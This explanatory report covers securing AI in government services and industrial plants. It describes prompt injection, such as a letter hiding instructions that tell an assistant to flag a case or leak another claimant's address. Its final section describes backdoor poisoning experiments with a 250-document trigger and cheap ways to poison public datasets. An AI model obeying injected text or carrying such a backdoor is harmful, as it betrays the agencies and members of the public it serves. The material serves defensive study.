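# Securing AI systems that handle sensitive data in government and critical infrastructure

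## What sensitive data passes through an AI system and how it is protected

Government departments and critical infrastructure operators use AI systems to search documents, sort correspondence, answer questions and monitor machinery. Critical infrastructure includes power, water, transport, health, finance and other services whose failure would endanger the public or the economy. Much of the data these AI systems process is sensitive, meaning that its disclosure or alteration would do harm. Sensitive data includes personal records, restricted or classified government information, and engineering data about physical plant, such as the settings of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

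Many of these systems now contain a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that follows instructions written in ordinary language. The LLM is usually an AI component, meaning a model or software built around a model that forms part of a larger system. The databases, access rules and network links around it hold most of the sensitive data.

### One request at a benefits agency

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency asks a document assistant whether a claimant's payment should change now that she lives with a partner. The assistant searches the agency's rules and the claimant's letters, then writes an answer. British departments have published records of real systems that cover most of the same stages. *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a chatbot that answers the public's questions using government web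 pages. It was then in a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (November 2025), from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits agency, describes software that reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day, sorts them by topic and flags writers who may need urgent help.

A caseworker's question may itself contain a name, a National Insurance number or a remark about someone's health. The caseworker can read and change it, and so can anyone who has stolen the caseworker's login. GOV.UK Chat checks each question for patterns that match phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. These patterns miss personal facts written in ordinary sentences, and DSIT acknowledges that any personal data they miss will reach the model. A benefits agency would struggle to use the same rule because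 its staff have to ask about particular people. The DWP scanner instead converts each letter to text, including handwriting, and removes the personal data before the model processes it. Staff receive a document number and a theme such as domestic abuse, and find the claimant in a separate system. The conversion software still handles the full letter, and anyone with access to both systems can use the number to identify a person in distress.

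The application between the user and the model is ordinary software. It adds the agency's standing instructions, fetches records and holds the passwords to the system's other parts. Its administrators can typically read whatever passes through it, and they can alter every later answer by editing the standing instructions. The application also has to check whether a caseworker may see a particular claimant's file. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access the task requires. An assistant that searches with its own broad access instead of the caseworker's breaks this rule and can show the caseworker files they could not open directly.

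The next step is retrieval, which means fetching an organisation's documents and adding them to a model's input so that it can answer from them. For its retrieval store, GOV.UK Chat divides about 100,000 web pages into roughly 700,000 passages and represents each as a list of numbers, so that the software can find passages close in meaning to the question. The pages are public, and a filter first removes types of document likely to contain personal data. A benefits agency's store would hold claimants' letters. It would be a second copy of the case files, and someone would have to keep its access rules matched to those on the originals. Anyone who posted a letter to the agency would also be adding text to its store, whereas GOV.UK Chat takes in only what government publishers release.

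The application then sends the question, the instructions and the retrieved passages to the model host, the company whose computers run the model. GOV.UK Chat used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 inside the government's own account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and DSIT reports that only people with access to that account can reach the data. The department encrypts questions and answers in storage and on the network. But the host's machine ordinarily has to decrypt text to process it, and an intruder on that machine could read it then. Confidential computing, which isolates the work inside protected hardware, is meant to prevent this. The more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth in importance among the field's tasks. An organisation that uses several models may also use a model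 gateway, a service that passes requests to all of them through one interface and often holds the keys to each. Whoever controls the gateway can read or alter the traffic to every model behind it.

Some assistants can do more than write text. DSIT's *Ask Ops Chatbot* describes an assistant for civil servants that searches two staff intranets, calculates figures such as leave entitlement and stores users' ratings in a database. Neither GOV.UK Chat nor the DWP scanner acts on a case, but a benefits assistant might have tools for sending letters or changing a claimant's bank details. It would then be an AI agent, software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Anyone whose text reaches the model might influence which tool runs, so many more people could alter a record than the staff who have permission to.

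The answer carries sensitive data back out of the system. GOV.UK Chat runs each draft answer through a further LLM check before the user sees it. Once the caseworker has the answer, nothing in the assistant prevents her from pasting it into a private email. Data loss prevention (DLP) software is meant to prevent this by detecting sensitive data and blocking it from leaving an approved place.

Finally, an AI system's logs can hold sensitive data. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions, answers and the model's responses for 12 months, and authorised members of its AI team can read them. The team also analyses questions and answers in Google's BigQuery, so a second cloud company holds some of the same material. At a benefits agency, a log like this would combine details that the case files keep separate. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the British and American cyber security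 agencies NCSC and CISA, tells organisations to treat logs as sensitive data and protect them from alteration as well as theft. The DWP deletes the data it used to classify each letter, which reduces what could be stolen but also leaves less evidence for an investigation.

### What differs from ordinary software

Security specialists judge a system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that only authorised people and programs can change it, and availability means that the service works when people need it. One can fail without the others. On the fourth day of a cyber-attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), claimants were still locked out of their online accounts, but the prime minister told MPs that there was no evidence so far of stolen personal data, according to Bureau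 of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the government attributed the attack to AI-enabled attackers, but it had not shown how they used AI, as KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* pointed out.

AI systems share these goals, and most of their weaknesses, with all other software. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) stress in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that AI models are fundamentally software systems and that many established practices still apply. But some properties of LLMs do not fit those practices well, and the most troublesome is that the model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

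Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in a model's input to make it act against its operator's wishes. For example, a claimant's letter could contain a line in white type telling an AI assistant to mark the case as urgent, or to add another claimant's address to its reply. In a conventional database, a programmer can mark where a user's text will go, and the database will never execute that text. An LLM has no equivalent protection because it predicts the next fragment of text from everything in its input, whether that came from the operator or a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the NCSC in December 2025, David C argues that engineers may never fully solve the problem, because the remedies try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that LLMs lack. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since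 an attacker can keep rewording the instructions.

David C instead recommends fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. One simple version lowers the model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a claimant's letter could then do no more than the claimant could. This looks like the soundest rule available, but the assistant could not compare the letter with other people's files, which may be just what the agency wanted it for. David C accepts that an LLM may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

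An AI system can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and small changes in wording can affect the answer, so a passed test is evidence of a low failure rate, not a guarantee. DSIT had GOV.UK Chat tested for jailbreaking (coaxing a chatbot into output outside its intended use) by the UK's AI Security Institute and again in a standard government security review. Both times, the testers found it resilient overall but noted that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

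The third difference is that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can retain traces of the training data. NCSC and CISA warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct that data by stealing the weights or by querying the model. An agency that trained a model on case files would create another copy of them, from which it could not easily delete a single claimant's data. GOV.UK Chat avoids this because its team doesn't train a model, and the DWP used artificial letters derived from redacted ones. Training also makes data poisoning possible, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model misbehaves.

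### Three groups of controls

The available protections fall into checks before deployment, inventories and runtime controls.

Checks before deployment establish what a system contains and how it behaves under attack. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, advises operators to inspect an imported model in an isolated zone, scan it for malicious code, confirm its origin with digital signatures and try hostile inputs on it. An AI bill of materials lists a system's models, datasets and software, along with their origins, so that inspectors know what to check. In practice, testing can be less thorough. The DWP tested its letter scanner on at least 15 artificial documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, a small set for software that processes 25,000 letters a day. Once the scanner was in live use, staff reviewed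 its results by hand every day and adjusted its thresholds.

An AI use inventory lists an organisation's AI applications, with each one's purpose, the data it uses and who is responsible for it. The British records are public examples of what an entry might contain. The weakness of any such inventory is that it misses tools nobody declares. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), attributes the spread of this "shadow AI" to gaps between security teams, business units and suppliers, where no single group watches for it.

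Runtime controls act while the system is running, through filtering, logging, access checks or shutdown. NSA asks operators to log inputs, outputs and errors, to set alerts for unusual patterns such as highly repetitive requests, and to be able to block a suspect user or cut every inbound connection at once.

None of the three is very effective alone. Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind the benefits assistant with a newer version. The earlier test results no longer apply, and NSA calls for a full evaluation before the new version goes live. The agency can order one only if its inventory shows which applications use that model. Monitoring may then reveal a change in behaviour if the earlier tests recorded normal behaviour. The inventory also depends on monitoring. A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses undeclared applications, and network logs may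 be the only way to discover them.

### Who answers for which part

Several organisations usually share the work of running one assistant. CoSAI proposes that exactly one party should be accountable for each component. Its example is a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot disclose personal data from a connected database. The table lists each party's duty in that example and the organisations that fill the same roles in the two British systems. GDS is the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK.

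| Party | Answers for | GOV.UK Chat | DWP letter scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's susceptibility to injection, and documenting known weaknesses | Anthropic | Facebook AI |
| Cloud host | Separation between customers, which limits the damage | AWS | AWS |
| Software supplier | Input checks, guardrails and limits on the data the application can reach | GDS | Mainly Accenture |
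| Operator | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, responding to incidents | GDS | DWP |

A customer's responsibilities depend on what it buys. Microsoft distinguishes a finished application that the supplier runs, a platform on which customers build their own application, and computing infrastructure on which they run everything themselves. Customers are responsible for more with each successive option. Even with a finished application, they manage their own data and their users' identities, access rights and conduct. Microsoft recommends starting with finished applications such as its Copilot because they require the least expertise from the customer. This is reasonable advice for an agency with few specialists, but Microsoft sells the product, and customers who run less of a system can usually inspect less of it.

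NCSC and CISA give suppliers more responsibility. Users often cannot see enough of a component to judge its risks, so the agencies want its provider to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain and to tell users about any risk it cannot remove. CoSAI's members include several such suppliers (Anthropic, Meta and IBM among them), and its scheme leaves the operator with a substantial share of the responsibility. Part of that share is unavoidable, because only the benefits agency can decide which of its files an assistant should reach.

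Courts may in any case hold the operator directly responsible. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger in 2024 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. CoSAI offers no evidence that naming owners in advance prevents leaks. It argues, more plausibly, that doing so shortens the dispute afterwards, when each supplier has a reason to blame another.

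### Official guidance since 2023

Claire W announced the UK-US development guidelines in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* on 27 November 2023, with 21 other agencies as partners. The guidelines were mainly for providers of AI systems and covered design, development, deployment and operation. The NSA-led guidance of April 2024 expanded on deployment and operation for organisations that run models built by someone else. It was written for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems (NSA, 2024). It expressly excluded organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others, and therefore much of the everyday office use of cloud assistants. More specialised documents followed, including advice on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and allied guidance on industrial control systems in December 2025 and on AI agents in May 2026. Crichton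 and colleagues report that their research centre, Georgetown University's CSET, collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents and reduced them to 258. Despite this volume of advice, they found a large gap between recommendation and practice, which they attributed partly to overlapping and sometimes conflicting advice, and partly to documents that set objectives without explaining how to meet them.

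## AI in power, water and other industrial control systems

A wrong output from an AI system in a power station or waterworks can damage equipment or injure people, as well as mislead staff or expose sensitive data, much of which describes the plant itself. Nine security agencies from seven countries address these risks in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. The principles mainly concern machine learning, LLMs and AI agents, but the agencies say operators may also apply them to the simpler statistical formulas and fixed control logic that plants have used for many years.

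### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site using the Purdue model, which sorts the site's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. Sensor readings travel up the levels and commands travel down. For each level, the table shows the equipment and the agencies' examples of AI.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | The devices supply data for training models |
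| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that run a piece of equipment | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software behind them | Predictive models that warn of early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, the databases that record a plant's readings over time | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
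| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | LLMs and AI agents for business processes; joint analysis of plant and office data |

AI at levels 0 to 3 is usually a predictive model, which learns from past readings to estimate a value or classify a condition. LLMs typically run on the business network at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A bad output from a model inside a level 1 controller could move a valve before anyone notices, while one on the business network can affect the plant only if a person acts on it or a network connection carries it to the lower levels.

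### Why operators want AI

Operators mostly want to repair equipment before it fails. Power Magazine describes a large utility in the southern United States that deployed more than 400 models to reduce forced outages across 67 coal and gas units. Other models improved fuel efficiency by 1% to 3%. The work saved about $60 million a year, or roughly $900,000 per unit, and cut annual carbon emissions by about 1.6 million tons. The savings appear to include fuel, so they do not show how many failures the models detected.

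Utilities now commonly use AI to help maintain their equipment. Compare the Cloud's *Power grids accelerate AI-driven maintenance* cites a 2026 GlobalData report that lists Ørsted, National Grid and Duke Energy among the companies combining sensor readings, inspection images and operating history to find deteriorating equipment. According to a survey in IBM's *Utilities in the AI era*, more than two in five utilities use AI for tasks such as predictive maintenance and outage management, but IBM sells AI to utilities and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

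Grids are also becoming harder to run. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) points to ageing equipment and the spread of small energy sources connected to the grid, and argues that operators need to make decisions faster than traditional methods allow. The American Public Power Association reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, also recognises this growing complexity in a white paper on AI. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have developed models that plan maintenance across a whole grid, from power plants to power lines.

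The Idaho workbook also cites a finding that 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. That figure covers many sectors, and the laboratory attributes most failures to a poor fit between business needs and an organisation's abilities, not to the technology. The finding is a good reason to doubt a vague plan to adopt AI, but a weaker reason to doubt a model trained for one narrow task on years of sensor data. Operators worry more about security. In a Cisco survey of over 1,000 industrial decision-makers, 40% called cybersecurity a top barrier to adopting AI, according to OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI*.

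### Predicting a generator failure

Before operators start an AI project, the agencies want them to ask whether an established tool would meet the need. A fixed temperature alarm, for example, is easier to test and maintain than a trained model. The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that is considering AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. These failures cause downtime and repair costs, so the company wants to detect potential failures 30 days in advance. That could give the operations team time to order parts and schedule the repair for a quiet period.

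The system needs the generator's past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it must process large amounts of plant data in near real time. The company adds three safety and security requirements:

- It must protect the collected data in storage and on the network, and log any access or changes.
- Data collection must not exceed an 80% bandwidth threshold, presumably to leave room for the commands and alarms that share the network.
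- False alarms must be rare, and alarms must give enough context for operators to act on them.

The project succeeds if it reduces downtime by 25%, reduces maintenance costs by 15% and raises overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. Overall equipment effectiveness is a combined measure of a machine's availability, speed and output quality.

The targets are helpfully specific, but the example has gaps. It never compares the AI system with a simpler alternative, which the agencies have just told operators to do. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could cost far more. It puts no number on "rare" false alarms, although the agencies say elsewhere that operators should compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Finally, a single generator may fail so seldom that a 25% fall in its downtime could be luck. The company could learn more, and sooner,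 by running the model on old records and counting how many past failures it would have predicted 30 days ahead.

The agencies' second example covers monitoring a maintenance system already in use. The system has read-only access to plant data, so it can recommend repairs but not change settings. Separate software flags any downtime prediction outside the usual range. If the system normally recommends a few hours of downtime a month and suddenly recommends three days, engineers can investigate before they stop the generator. Dashboards track the system's performance, ideally on screens the operators already use. An audit trail records the time of each input and output, so investigators can reconstruct how a bad recommendation arose. The agencies also want specialists to attack the system regularly to find its weaknesses.

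Outlier detection should catch sudden changes, but it is poor at catching missed failures because a prediction that nothing needs repair looks normal. Staff can find those misses only by comparing the predictions with what breaks.

### Sending data out of the plant

Read-only access does not fully protect a plant. If the AI server logs in to the plant network to fetch readings, an intruder who takes over the server can use the same connection. The agencies therefore prefer push-based designs, in which software inside the plant sends selected data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant network.

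NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued with seven partner agencies in January 2026, describes how to build such a link. Every connection should start from inside the plant. The historian sends a copy of its records one way to a second historian in a demilitarised zone, a separate network segment between the plant and the office. Office software, which could include an AI system, proves its identity and then queries the copy. A supplier who needs to reach a machine connects to a gateway in the same zone. The gateway relays the session, and the operator can monitor it.

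Software settings can make a link one-way, but someone may change them by mistake. A data diode avoids this problem because its hardware can carry data in only one direction. NCSC cautions that a diode guarantees only the direction of flow. It could still carry a confidential diagram out of the plant, so staff must still decide what to send. CISA and its partners recommend sending only the measurements or summaries the model needs, through a staging area with an audit record.

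This choice matters most for engineering data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic and schematics. The agencies warn that these records have lasting value to attackers. Plant equipment often stays in service for decades, and a diagram of it may stay accurate for just as long, whereas an operator can change a stolen password within minutes. An attacker could use the diagram to work out which controller to target and which safety mechanism to disable first. Temperatures, pressures and flow rates usually lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces that reveal how the plant operates. The agencies advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those on computers that outsiders control. Operators who follow this advice strictly will struggle to use a cloud assistant for repairs, because it would need the manuals and diagrams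 to be of much help.

Push-based designs also limit what AI can do. A model outside the plant can advise on next month's repairs, but it cannot adjust a turbine second by second without a connection back in. NSA (2025) therefore qualifies its recommendation to push data to a separate AI system with "where appropriate". When a model runs inside a controller, operators must rely on testing and on fixed limits on the controller's actions.

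### Zero trust in a plant

A one-way link protects a plant only if there is no easier way in, and many plants also allow remote access for staff and suppliers. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, addresses this problem. Under zero trust, being inside a network does not entitle anyone to access. Defenders assume an intruder has already got in, and they keep checking each user and device. These rules would be just as useful for an AI system with an account on the plant network, although the guide does not discuss AI.

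CISA and its partners say in their guide that plants cannot simply copy the zero trust measures used in offices. An office can lock out a user whose login looks suspicious, but an operator locked out during an emergency might be unable to stop a machine. Plants therefore need emergency access, such as short-lived "break-glass" accounts that they audit closely. Encryption can delay urgent commands, so the guide usually puts more weight on digital signatures, which show who sent a command and whether anyone has altered it. Actively scanning a network for weaknesses can also knock an old device offline.

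The guide strongly recommends routing remote access through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in and requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. It also advises against linking office and plant login systems, because an intruder who steals office credentials could then reach the plant's systems. The December principles add that logs should record each AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, James Maude of the security company BeyondTrust recommends reducing permanent access rights, so that a single stolen identity does less damage.

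Recent attacks suggest that many utilities have more basic weaknesses to fix. Water Online's *SWAN Corner* describes how attackers exploit water utilities' internet-facing controllers. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure in August. Two months later, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covered research showing that the attackers' tools are improving. Utilities that don't use AI can still have exposed controllers, but an AI product that needs an inbound connection could expose another one.

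### Testing, intervention and fallback

The agencies recommend testing an AI system in stages, starting on equipment set aside for testing. Early tests can use rough simulations, which let engineers find and fix faults quickly. Later tests should be more realistic and include hardware in the loop, which typically means connecting a real controller to a simulated plant. The controller receives realistic signals and sends real commands, but no turbine or pump responds to them. The AI system should move to the live plant only after sufficient testing, which the agencies do not define, and testing should continue after the move. The agencies also advise against exposing live plant data in test environments, which makes realistic tests harder to build.

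Many operators will find even this sequence difficult. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, observes that AI security research often assumes transparent models and controlled test environments. Operators, however, run their plants continuously, use suppliers' models they cannot inspect, and have limited time for tests. A model that passes a test may also become less accurate later if the production process changes.

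Operators need a plan for when the AI system fails in live use. The December principles call for a known good state, a recorded condition or set of limits that defines safe operation, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup. They also call for thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. If the AI system only gives advice, staff can review its recommendations as they would any other proposed change to the plant. If it controls equipment directly, the agencies want points at which a person can intervene, because a problem may escalate before operators notice it.

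If a waterworks uses a model to set its chlorine dose, engineers could define a permitted range in the conventional controller, where the model cannot change it. If the model requested a dose outside that range, the controller would use its ordinary dosing rule instead and alert an operator, who would check the water with a separate sensor. The controller would still apply a wrong dose that fell within the range, so the range has to be narrow enough that every dose in it is safe.

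Old equipment makes recovery harder. CISA's zero trust guide notes that some plant devices cannot make backups, and that others require manual downloads or save only part of what is needed. The operator of such a device may have no complete copy of its known good state to restore.

Manual control is also less dependable than the advice implies. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 industrial security professionals by SANS, a cybersecurity training company. Only 15% said their sites could run by hand for more than 48 hours, and another 40% did not know. In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) likewise found engineers less confident than security chiefs. Seven security vendors sponsored the SANS survey, and several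 sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, but their sponsorship is unlikely to explain why so many respondents said they did not know.

The survey was about cyberattacks, which can disable far more than one AI system. A plant that loses only its maintenance model can usually go back to scheduled inspections. The results are more worrying for plants where AI takes over routine control, because the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

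### LLMs and safety decisions

The agencies judge that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They mean physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release or a dam failure. Their main reason is that an LLM can invent a plausible but false answer. They add that an LLM's answers can vary and that it is difficult to trace how a model reached a decision. Models have improved since December 2025, but a lower error rate does not make a decision easier to trace in a safety audit. The agencies say it remains an open question whether current tools for explaining models are adequate for OT.

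Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal told SC Media that the unpredictability of LLMs creates unacceptable risk where human safety is at stake. Darktrace contributed to the principles, so his support is not independent.

The judgement doesn't rule out LLMs that only advise. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, has built aLLarMa, an application that answers plain-language questions about real-time and past grid alarms and operational data (EPRI, 2026). EPRI presents it as a way to explore whether AI can be used safely with such data. aLLarMa brings an LLM closer to the control room than the business networks where the agencies usually expect LLMs to be used.

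An AI system that only gives advice can also be dangerous. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical power transmission operator whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident records and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The human operator, who is short of time and tired of alerts, accepts the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. A one-way link would not prevent this, because the bad instruction reaches the plant through the human operator.

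Thapa and colleagues recommend strict limits on what AI systems can access and do, along with human approval and a way to reverse changes. Human approval fails in their scenario, so the other measures matter more. The operator could also check the recommendation against a source the assistant does not use. The December principles suggest training staff to do this using separate temperature, vibration or voltage readings, or their own senses.

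The CSIRO scenario is not a real incident, and the December principles cite no case in which an AI system harmed a plant. Their caution about LLMs is based on the models' known weaknesses. Those weaknesses are enough to justify keeping LLMs away from safety decisions, but they give little idea of how often an advisory system would cause harm.

### AI inside suppliers' equipment

An operator may have AI in its plant without having chosen it. The December principles say that suppliers increasingly build AI into OT devices, for example to predict changes in grid frequency. Some of these products may need an internet connection to work, so a plant that has separated its networks could acquire an outside connection through a routine equipment purchase. The agencies also warn that suppliers may not disclose functions that make external connections or alter engineering work.

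The agencies want operators to use contracts to prevent this. The supplier should disclose its product's AI features, provide a software bill of materials, and state where any models run. It should also tell the operator if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. The agencies suggest asking whether the product can work on site without constant internet access, and specifying when the operator may turn off its AI features. The contract should also state whether the supplier may train models on the plant's data.

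A large power company may be able to insist on such terms, but a small waterworks buying a standard pump controller probably has little bargaining power. Contracts for new products also don't cover equipment already in place. According to CISA's zero trust guide, older OT products rarely come with a software bill of materials. Staff can also introduce shadow AI, for example by using a public chatbot to diagnose a fault or write code.

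Monitoring network traffic may detect some of this AI. The December principles recommend logging the data that leaves each device, which could reveal a controller that contacts its supplier's cloud service. Because active scans can disrupt old equipment, inventories of plant devices generally rely on passive monitoring, which observes traffic without sending any. Traffic monitoring would miss a model that runs entirely inside a controller, so operators still need suppliers to disclose what their products contain.

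### Voluntary advice and missing standards

The December principles create no legal duties, unlike the EU's rules for infrastructure operators. The NCSC likewise describes its connectivity principles as goals, not minimum requirements. Both documents can help operators that already want to improve, but neither requires operators or suppliers to change.

An operator that wants to go further has few standards to follow. The agencies say international technical standards for AI are broadly designed for IT systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They point to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, on AI security guidance, baseline requirements and data supply chains. All three are general, so operators must judge how well they apply to a plant.

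Cost is also an obstacle, because a utility with little money may be unable to replace an old controller or build a realistic test system. According to *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition's report of 17 November 2026 calls for better funding for such operators and for ways to protect equipment they cannot patch.

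## Checking data and models before deployment

A waterworks can use its purchase contract to find out which model runs inside a pump controller, but even the supplier may not know whether someone tampered with the model's training data. Companies first train an LLM on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can try to poison that text by publishing a web page. An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Even the staged tests that plants use would therefore miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to include the trigger.

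### Poisoning with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough to poison a model, however large its training dataset. Researchers had previously measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Larger models looked safer by that measure, because an attacker who needed to control 0.1% of the data would have to supply more text as the dataset grew. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

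The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The table shows how small a share of that text 250 poisoned documents made up.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
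| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after seeing the trigger, was harmless. The researchers measured it by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did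 not protect it.

Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the team taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to an agency that adapts a model to its own work, because outside contractors often supply the examples. However, Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical such an attack is than on how practical it is to poison web text.

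These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a model that a government uses today. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the current leading models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold at larger sizes. It also may not hold for subtler behaviour, since earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it write gibberish. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

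Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any chosen document into a company's training data, rather than the number of documents needed. This is a fair point, but after the experiment, defenders can no longer assume that a very large dataset dilutes a small amount of poison until it is harmless.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how much of the effect of poisoned pretraining data remains after post-training. The poisoned text took the form of public discussion and was meant to make models prefer one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured entity from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of that effect remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. In models with 709 million and 1.3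 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

These figures are encouraging, but the largest of these models was a tenth the size of the largest in the 2025 experiment. The planted behaviour was also a general slant rather than a backdoor. Post-training can correct a slant because the slant affects ordinary answers, but it may have less effect on a backdoor if the trigger never appears during post-training.

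Poisoning can also make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, P_poisoned is the perplexity of the model trained on it, and P_clean is that of a matching clean model. Δ approximately followed a power law, so each tenfold cut in the poisoned share reduced the damage by a roughly constant factor. The backdoor's success in the 2025 experiment depended on the number of poisoned documents, whereas this general damage depends on their share. An attacker who adds a few hundred documents to a huge dataset could therefore plant a backdoor without making the model noticeably worse, so good scores on ordinary tests don't show that the data was clean.

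### Records, encryption and access

In May 2025, the NSA and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which explains how to protect the data used to train and run AI systems. The advice is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including critical infrastructure operators.

The agencies first want organisations to keep provenance records, which state where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Ideally, these records sit in a signed database that lets people add entries but not change old ones. The records can't show whether the data was false to begin with, but if the benefits agency later discovers that one contractor supplied false letters, it can use them to find every dataset that contains those letters.

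Provenance is hardest to establish for web data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address controls what the next user downloads from it. NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker could often buy enough addresses to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. They also cite an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by editing it just before it published a copy for download. Together with the 250-document result, these figures suggest that getting text into a dataset may be easier than Anthropic's argument implies, at least for developers who download public datasets without checking them.

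The remaining advice on storage and access is closer to ordinary security practice. Organisations should encrypt data in storage, on the network and during processing, and control access according to the data's sensitivity. The output of an AI system should generally have the same classification as its input. At the benefits agency, a summary of a claimant's medical letter would need the same protection as the letter. The agencies also recommend masking, which replaces personal details with realistic false ones so that developers can train a model without seeing the originals. Encryption and masking mainly protect confidentiality, and they do little against an attacker who has already altered the data.

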